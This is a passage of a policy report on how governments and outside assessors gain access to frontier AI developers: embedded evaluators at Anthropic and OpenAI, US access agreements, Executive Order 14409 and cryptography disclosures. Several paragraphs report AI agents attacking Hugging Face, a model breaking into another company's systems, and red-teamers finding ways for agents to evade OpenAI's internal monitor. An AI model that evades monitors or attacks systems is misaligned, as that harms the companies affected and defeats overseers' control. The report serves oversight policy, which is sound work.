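Findings have most clearly led to action through public advice. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. It could do this without a new law or a developer's consent. The results came out on 1 December, so it is too early to know whether organisations followed the advice.

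AISI has also influenced other governments by example. Australia opened its own centre in 2026, after Leung visited officials there, and in May the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules similar to the British approach. These cases show that governments like the idea of a testing institute, but not that any particular finding changed a government's mind.

### What a small country could build

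Ten people on AISI's top ordinary salary would cost £1.45 million a year. If overheads, computing and outside experts doubled that, a small institute would cost about £3 million, less than a twentieth of AISI's budget. The models are cheap to run. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy probably cost around $2,000 in usage, based on the median.

With Inspect, the team wouldn't have to write its own testing software. It could begin with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, the best closed models would be roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable at these tasks as the open ones. The team could narrow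 that gap by paying for ordinary access to the closed models, though their safeguards would hide some of what they can do.

A ten-person team should probably write the tests that no larger institute will write for it, such as whether safeguards work in the national language or whether a model can attack the software that runs the country's hospitals. It could leave labour-intensive general tests to others. Building a hardened cyber range, for example, would occupy much of the team for months, and the next model might solve it on the first day.

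Its staff could spend the rest of their time reading what AISI and the developers publish and explaining it to ministers. A country with no frontier developer will often lack pre-release access, and it has little to offer a company in exchange for it. But much of the material it needs is already public, and many governments have nobody whose job is to read it.

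## Offices near the developers and staff placed inside them

A government that reads everything developers publish will still miss what their staff know but haven't written down. Engineers know which of their test results they distrust, which training run went oddly, and which colleague might know why. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. It passes between people mainly through conversation, shared work and hiring.

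In a study published in 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded using published papers alone, and that every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. Those people withheld some details on purpose and left out others because they didn't realise the details mattered.

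Frontier AI probably involves a lot of this sort of knowledge. Getting the best performance out of a model is partly a craft. Engineers take what they know from one company to the next, which is easy in California because its courts don't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. So the developers learn about each other in ways that officials in London or Washington can't.

Distance slows ordinary work too. At 5 p.m. in London it is usually 9 a.m. in San Francisco, so a tester who hits a problem in the morning may wait until evening for an engineer in California to answer. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, and a few such waits would use up much of a test that short.

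Banking offers some evidence that being nearby improves oversight. The economists Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after US bank regulators closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more and ran a higher risk of failure than similar banks. The analogy with AI is loose, because bank examiners could inspect the books, whereas an office in San Francisco doesn't by itself give officials the right to inspect anything at an AI developer.

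### Public outposts in the Bay Area

In May 2024, the British government announced that AISI would open an office in San Francisco to hire Bay Area engineers, work more closely with the developers based there, and strengthen ties with the United States. The office was due to open that summer as a branch of the London headquarters, with a small technical team under a research director.

The government has since said very little about how many people work at the office or what they have found out. AISI held a conference in the area that November, where developers discussed the safety frameworks they had promised at a summit in Seoul. The office may have helped AISI get early access to models later, but Google DeepMind is based in London and other developers have staff there, so AISI might have got the same access without the office. Outsiders could at least judge how well the office serves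 its first purpose if AISI published how many of its Bay Area hires would have refused to move to London.

Other governments went to the Bay Area earlier, with different aims. Denmark appointed the world's first technology ambassador, Casper Klynge, in 2017 and based the post in Silicon Valley. The government reasoned that a few technology companies now affected Danes as much as many foreign states did, so Denmark should practise diplomacy with them. An ambassador can meet executives and hear what worries them, which is a lot for a country of six million people, but has to take what they say on trust. Klynge left for a government affairs job at Microsoft in 2020. Microsoft gained his contacts in European governments, though the move doesn't show that he went easy on any company as ambassador.

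The European Union opened its San Francisco office in 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, who had worked on the EU's digital laws. The office can explain those laws to companies and tell Brussels how the companies intend to comply. Like the Danish ambassador's post, it is diplomatic and doesn't test models.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which opened in Mountain View in 2015, buys commercial technology for the armed forces and aims to sign prototype contracts within 60 to 90 days. Soldiers then try the products, so the unit learns how well they work in practice. It learns much less about models that a company hasn't offered for sale, or about a company that objects to how the military wants to use its models, as Anthropic did.

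All of these outposts can pick up early hints. Someone who hears over lunch that a company is nervous about a new model can't prove anything, but can tell an evaluator at home what to ask for. For that to help, the outpost needs regular contact with a testing institute, and only AISI's office belongs to one.

### Secondments

A secondment lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed time. The Pentagon has sent officers to work in companies for about a year at a time since the 1990s. It may also by law exchange civilian staff with companies for between three months and two years. The civilians it sends must afterwards work for the government for twice the length of their posting, which is sensible because a company could otherwise hire the best of them before they came back.

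Developers' staff can also take roles in government. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They bring current knowledge, but they have a potential conflict of interest because the Army buys from the industry they work in.

An official seconded to a developer for a year would return much better at reading technical reports. But secondees do the developer's work and normally have to keep its secrets, so they can't report what they find to their government. They also aren't asked to look for problems, which is an embedded assessor's job.

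### METR inside Anthropic

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, an essay by Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, explains why assessors might need to work inside a developer. Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, during internal deployment. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the OpenAI system that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier.

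METR tried a partial version of this approach in early 2026. Four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could go into the public report.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access". Six of them have company laptops, desks, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*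 (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) sets out the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026, in Chinese) reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and gets its funding from individuals, charities and public bodies including AISI.

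### What METR found

METR had begun working at Anthropic two months before the announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In about six person-months of work, they held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

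They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. When they included other companies' models in the benchmark analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier models scored too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Despite this uncertainty, their estimate is the best outside answer so far to a question that published benchmarks hadn't settled.

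METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to remove anything non-public from this report, rather than only the narrow categories it announced in October. METR still published its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

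METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public sentence was defensible, but it would have given a minister a more reassuring picture than Anthropic itself had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they might already have crossed the company's early warning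 threshold.

A separate review, from 20 October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

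Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, but without them outsiders were likely to overestimate the monitoring, and they wouldn't have known this if METR hadn't seen the full version.

This review provides little evidence about embedding. It was light, based only on the internal report, and done under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A government could get much of the same benefit by having two cleared officials read the private report for a week.

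### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a more restricted programme. OpenAI decides which items each assessor needs from a list that includes training checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

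- **Apollo Research** has six people there for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again as well.
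- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well the company's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right.

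OpenAI can redact confidential information from reports and ask for delays. In Apollo Research's case, it can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what it couldn't see or publish as essential to the deal.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes far. They can't publish something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal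 Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

These rules keep assessors from learning much of the tacit knowledge that is the best reason to place them inside a company. An engineer with doubts about a monitor is unlikely to share them if the company will hear about the conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

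| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | Who publishes | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (October terms) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR | Narrow categories agreed in advance |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | METR | Anything non-public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and records; approved employees | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence |
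| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from one training run | METR | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests | Transluce | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Goodfire, but mostly reports to OpenAI | Confidential information |
| Resident bank examiner | Any record the examiner asks for | Almost nobody | Nothing |

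Even a short, narrow assignment can be useful. Earlier in 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they started. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may have had other reasons for the change, but none of AISI's published tests of finished models could have revealed that those runs weren't monitored.

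### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. As in banking, somebody who is there every week notices more than somebody who receives a quarterly report. But US examiners can demand a bank's records, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change. METR has no such powers and is there because Anthropic invited it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly for this reason and partly because METR has a small staff and social ties to the industry. METR itself said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

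The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also had far more people on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 (about 65 examiners) than METR has at Anthropic (six). Even 65 weren't enough. Traders in JPMorgan's London office built up positions that eventually lost over $6 billion, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had kept its examiners poorly informed about them. Examiners have a legal right to every document, but they still need to know which ones to request.

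Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but through compulsory fees that they can't withhold when they dislike a finding. Anthropic gives METR free use of its models for the work but no money, which avoids the usual conflict of interest but leaves the scrutiny dependent on charitable funding. It does pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on all frontier developers, which a public body would collect and distribute, would come closest to the banking model.

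### Capture and rotation

Bank examiners are also a well-known example of the risk of regulatory capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one manager told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings of her colleagues being timid with the bank. She said her bosses fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

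A 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi gives a better idea of how common the problem is than such stories can. Federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule, so the economists could compare how each rated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often. The choice of examiner evidently makes a big difference to the result, although state supervisors may be lenient because they worry about the local economy rather than because they like the bankers.

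The usual remedy is rotation. US banking agencies move examiners to a different bank every few years, and US law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step down after five years. Each rotation loses some expertise. If an assessor needs a month to learn a developer's systems, that takes up a twelfth of a one-year term but most of a six-week stay like Transluce's.

In AI, though, rotating individuals (for example, changing which METR employee sits at Anthropic) probably wouldn't do much. The stays are too short for anyone to start siding with the developer, and the other pressures would also apply to a replacement. An assessor's whole organisation depends on the developer to invite it back. Its staff may want jobs at a developer one day, and METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

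Alternating between organisations, as the banking supervisors did, would be more useful. If METR and Apollo assessed the same company's monitoring in turn, a large difference between their findings would be a warning sign. Few organisations have the expertise, however, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that developers had discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. They had also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, which would discourage anyone with a complaint from raising it.

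Repeatable tests would also help, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team can rerun a test to check whether the first team was too lenient, which it can't do with fifteen interviews.

### Getting the findings to a government

Bank examiners report directly to a public authority, mostly in secret, whereas METR's findings go to the public after Anthropic has edited them. Governments receive only that edited version unless someone arranges otherwise. So an embedded assessor may learn more about the developer without the government learning much more.

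Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full version of METR's report on its research. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The British state helps to fund METR through AISI, but Parliament can't read the full report.

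Anthropic has a reasonable case against giving the report to a committee that could publish it, but a much weaker one against showing it to a few officials at AISI, who already handle unreleased models. The simplest fix is for the agreements to let an embedded assessor brief named public officials, without asking first, on everything it found, including what the company redacted. Governments that fund assessors could make this a condition of the funding. They should also name the official who receives the briefing, or the findings may go no further than the testing institute.

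Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy, and gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide it.

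## Access agreements between developers and the US government

Byrne had to ask for METR's full report as a favour, because Parliament has no agreement with Anthropic that entitles it to one. The US government has had a written agreement with Anthropic since August 2024 and later signed others with several of the company's competitors. These agreements have given officials early access to some models, but they gave developers little protection when the government wanted more than it had agreed to.

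### From two agreements to five

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. They didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or cover the other frontier developers.

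The institute published some results anyway. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published a report on each. But it did this voluntarily, and CAISI could stop publishing in 2026, presumably without breaking any agreement.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers to report on their largest models. The voluntary memoranda remained in place, and CAISI and the two companies later renegotiated them. The memoranda probably lasted, although nobody could enforce them, because both sides benefited. The companies got tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and officials got early access to models without having to persuade Congress.

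In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers covered to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Meta was not among the five. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model later broke into another company's systems during a security test, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). An agreement might not have helped, since OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents despite theirs.

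### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

A May draft of Trump's executive order on frontier AI would have let developers give the government access up to 90 days before a model's wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump called off the signing. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a sequence:

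1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
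3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order's 30 days come before release to partners, though news stories often describe them as coming before public release. Partners can get a model weeks before the public does, so the cut from 90 days is smaller than it looks. Under the order, the government could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, a month before Anthropic's partners but 12 days after the company's own staff.

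The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered a single day would still be taking part. A full 30 days is generous compared with the time AISI had for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it isn't long enough to replace a test that turns out to be too easy.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't be a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

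The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure whenever the government has a developer's model. These rules make disclosure less risky for developers, so they should make developers more forthcoming. They could also slow the flow of information to the agencies that need it. If an NSA tester finds a problem that matters to a hospital regulator, a strict nondisclosure rule might prevent the tester from passing it on. The Congressional Research Service warns that holding sensitive details about several companies' models makes the government a more attractive target for thieves.

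Two clauses limit the order's legal force. It doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. So if officials delay a developer's model or refuse to accept a hospital as a trusted partner, neither the developer nor the hospital can rely on the order in court.

### The NSA's double role

The NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that research centres which already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

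This would be an improvement, although it would use up some of the 30 days. The centres would also be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA belongs to the department that funds them. They would probably catch technical errors, but they seem less likely to tell the Pentagon that it had designated a model for political reasons.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. This seems easy to do, with little reason to object. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that, for example, any electricity company above a certain size qualifies.

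### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2 of the order deals with the flaws that models find in other people's software. It directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days with the NSA, CISA, the national cyber director, and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate different groups' scans of the same software, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and get the patches to those who need them.

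If models keep improving at finding software flaws, someone has to do this. Otherwise, several companies could scan the same popular program in the same week, and the few people who maintain it would have to sort through hundreds of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms.

Patches may be the most useful part of the order for a small bank, because it can install them without understanding the model that found the flaws. The order also directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, though many of these organizations would have nobody to operate such a model.

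The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury didn't specifically request money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The clearinghouse also needs very good security, because a central list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be valuable to attackers.

### June 2026: how voluntary was it?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had unveiled the models only days earlier and took both offline for everyone, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Commerce needed neither Anthropic's consent nor a designation by the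 NSA's director, whose benchmark wasn't due until August.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable stayed offline, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. Critics found this absurd. One possible reason for the decision is that officials could vet a small group of defenders but not the general public.

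The case against Fable itself looks weaker. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Officials might have had classified evidence he hadn't seen, but if so, they needed to explain why it applied to Fable and not to the other models.

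Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the administration's feud with Anthropic was the real motive. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, is also very critical, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. These judgements are compatible, since a government can have a good reason to restrict a model and still choose a bad way to do it.

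OpenAI felt the effects the same day Mythos returned. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it began with a preview for about 20 customers. Accounts of the government's role differ:

- O'Brien reports that only customers approved by the administration could use the model.
- OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which stops short of approval.
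- The White House said it was collaborating with developers. The administration has emphasised that its framework is voluntary, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes.

Sharing a customer list may have differed little in practice from getting it approved. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen what could happen to a model that officials disliked, so it was unlikely to keep a customer they objected to. The Center for American Progress also cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, which suggests that the launch needed the administration's approval.

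A rough calculation shows why a developer would comply. The limited preview lasted at least 12 days. Suppose OpenAI thought that export controls would keep the model offline for 60 days. Complying then meant a shorter expected delay if refusing had more than a one-in-five chance (12/60) of leading to controls. OpenAI complied, but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

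The episode may also have discouraged candour. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for coming to Washington in April with a warning about Mythos that "got everyone really worried", though he granted that there was some truth in it. In the simple disclosure model, developers hide every result below twice the cost of disclosing it. If fear of the government's reaction adds 0.1 to that cost, developers hide another fifth of all possible results. The most alarming results are already hidden, so the additional ones are moderately worrying results that officials would want to see early.

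### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, the White House presented the final text to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. It didn't let anyone scan or photograph the text, so even companies that agreed to the terms have largely had to work from memory.

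Most public knowledge of the contents comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the meeting and Nolan's article give similar accounts:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It leaves out open-weight models and doesn't restrict them after release.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the reviews.
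- The government wants models that are close to release rather than early versions.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

The preference for nearly finished models has the advantage that officials test roughly what customers will get. But it leaves out most internal deployment, including cases like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose unusual behaviour went back to early May.

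Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a big change, since companies rely on their newest models for their own work. But it could also mean government employees, which fits better with the order's call for insider-risk rules to protect models the government holds.

The main problem with leaving out open-weight models is timing. CAISI can test them after release, but by then the developer can't recall the weights if the tests go badly. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no interest in pleasing Washington (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). American open-weight developers might volunteer if they were allowed to. Mitchell (2026)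 reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering allowing this.

The framework also has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model basically amounted to telling companies they would know one when they made one. That may work for OpenAI, which talks to officials regularly, but a smaller company would have to guess whether its model was covered.

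| Arrangement | Developers | When the government gets a model | Who acts for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memoranda | OpenAI, Anthropic | Before and after public release | US AI Safety Institute |
| May 2026 agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Before public release | CAISI |
| Order 14409 | Any that volunteer | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA director decides which models count |
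| August framework, as reported | Developers of leading closed models that volunteer | Close to release, for up to 30 days | Officials from several agencies |

### Still unpublished

The White House hasn't published the framework. Many people had expected to read it, because the order classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for its release in September. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not say which models it covered. The administration was still withholding key documents in November.

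The benchmark is worth keeping secret because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to procedural details, such as who reviews a model, how long they have and how a company becomes a trusted partner.

Secrecy seems to favour the biggest developers, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Those developers commented on the draft, while their smaller competitors mostly weren't part of the discussions. Nolan found that some smaller and open-source companies expect customers to prefer models that look "government-approved". Others think exemption helps them catch up because they face fewer obstacles. Who is right depends on how customers behave, and it's too early to tell.

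In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public agreement with Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for independent audits, stronger internal controls and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. ABC News found in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The commitment may improve what developers know about their own models, but it would narrow the information gap with the government only if the auditors' findings reached officials.

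### The cryptography disclosures

The order provides for dangerous models and for software flaws. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. These weaknesses fit neither category well. Replacing a cryptographic method can take many years because it means changing every system that uses it, whereas a company can patch a program in days.

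Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptography findings. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer cryptographic methods faster, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

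The NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement didn't announce a pause. As with GPT-5.6, the request had no clear basis in any agreement, but this time the developers don't seem to have simply accepted it.

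Voluntary disclosure worked well here in one respect. The companies told the government about a very sensitive finding before publishing it, without a law or fixed procedure forcing them to. But the arrangement depended on their judgement about whom to tell and when, and a less careful developer with the same finding could have published it or kept quiet.

The recipient also has mixed interests, since a weakness that alarms the NSA's defenders may be useful to its spies. The government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. However, the process's 2017 charter allows for agreements with private partners that restrict what the government may share. A confidentiality clause that makes a developer willing to talk could therefore keep knowledge of a flaw from the agencies most likely to argue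 for fixing it.

Anthropic was more open about a different set of results. On 30 November, it published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of outside cryptographers found that the main attack didn't break the US standards, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Outsiders can't check the unpublished weaknesses in this way. Withholding those is probably right while they remain exploitable, but the companies and the government should agree on a date or condition for publishing them.

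In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. This is a good argument against a long pause, but it's less convincing against a delay of a few months that gives defenders a head start.

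### Are voluntary deals worth having?

The best feature of voluntary agreements is speed. Officials wrote the August framework in 60 days, far less time than the EU took to pass its AI Act. Voluntary agreements can also adapt to a model nobody expected. Developers that trust their testers may offer more than lawmakers would think to require, such as a version with weaker safeguards and an engineer to help set it up. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the framework to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results. Officials need those answers, and people answer more fully when they aren't worried about how the listener will use what they say.

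That trust suffered in June, when Anthropic lost two products overnight even though it had been giving the government access for nearly two years. One of Axios' sources said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This motive leads developers to give the government access to their models, but it also encourages them to present their results in whatever way is least likely to upset the officials in charge.

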